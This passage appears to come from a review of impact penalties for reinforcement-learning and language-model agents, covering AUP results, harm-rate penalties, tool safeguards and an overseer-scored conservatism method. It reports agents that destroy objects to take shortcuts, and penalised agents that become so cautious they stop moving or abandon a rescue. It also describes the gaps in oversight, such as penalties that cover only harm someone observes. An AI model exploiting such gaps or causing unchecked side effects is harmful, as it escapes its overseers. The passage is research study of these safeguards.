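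They also scored only green cells. An agent that cleared the yellow growth or destroyed the spawners would have scored no worse for it, although this was the main failure of the 2019 penalty. In theory, AUP should discourage this behaviour, but we can't tell from the score whether it did.

It is also unclear why one arbitrary goal works. Turner and colleagues suggest that wrecking patterns makes many goals harder at once, so almost any goal will reflect the damage. But they were surprised to find that four or eight goals did worse than one. A goal based on a random formula instead of the autoencoder prevented 48% of the side effects on the spawner task and only a small share on other tasks. When the penalty's weight was five times its usual value, the agent became more cautious, and at still higher weights it stopped moving entirely.

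As *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) puts it, the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. Better training would therefore not remove the weakness that Filan's hurricane case exposed.

### Training work since 2025

Newer penalties of this type have not necessarily been tested in harder environments. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the difference between $Q$ for an action and $Q$ for a no-op in small gridworlds that contain breakable vats. In the simplest gridworld, 4% of vats survived without the penalty and more than 99% survived with it. Only the agent moves in these gridworlds, so the results don't show how the penalty would perform in random environments.

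A penalty can prevent a desirable change. On another board, a person is trapped in a vat that blocks the agent's shortcut. Without a penalty, the agent smashed the vat to take the shortcut, which freed the person in 99% of runs. With the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3%. Adding a reward for the person's wellbeing brought it back above 99%.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deals with chance more directly. It penalizes an action in proportion to its "harm rate" relative to a reference action, which the designer can specify or take from a baseline policy. One of its medical examples is surgery that leaves some early-stage patients worse off than a gentler treatment would have. An average benefit can conceal such cases. However, the transition probabilities alone do not determine how many individuals an action harms, because that depends on how each individual would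 have fared under the reference action with the same luck.

### Language-model agents

A no-op is harder to define for the many current agents that are language models and act by writing text and calling software tools. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, point out that such an agent has no fixed list of actions, because its actions are implicit in the text it produces. Changing one word may change the action completely or not at all, so they compare broader features of actions instead of individual words. Producing no text is not clearly a no-op either, because a user waiting for a reply will react to silence.

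Rollouts are also a problem for language-model agents because, according to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), they mostly lack a forward model, a component that predicts the state an action will lead to. Some newer agents prompt the language model to predict the outcome, but current models do poorly on formal questions about interventions and counterfactuals. An agent about to restructure a company's database would need to predict both what the change will do and what would happen to the database without it.

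In practice, developers tend to use other safeguards. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes tests that use simulated tools, so that risky actions show up without doing harm. It also describes programs that block tool calls that are hard to reverse. A tool's provider can also label it as read-only or destructive, though the label is only advisory. These methods classify an action by its type and don't compare its results with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

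*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) does carry AUP's formula over to language models, but it applies the penalty when the agent chooses an action, not during training. Several overseers, which can be smaller models, score every action the agent is considering. The penalty adds up how far each score differs from the same overseer's score for a baseline action:

$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)|.$$

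The baseline action $a_0$ can be a no-op, but the language-model tests used substitutes. In a set of text-based adventure games with no option to do nothing, the baseline action was the choice with the fewest ethical violations, and the method reduced violations to near the target rates.

The weight on the penalty rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one. Under mild conditions, this keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below a level the designer sets, for any sequence of states, so the guarantee holds in random and chaotic environments. But it assumes that the baseline action never causes harm, which would be false for the driver who lets go of the wheel. It also covers only harm that somebody observes and reports, while impact penalties were originally meant to discourage side effects that nobody had thought to look for.
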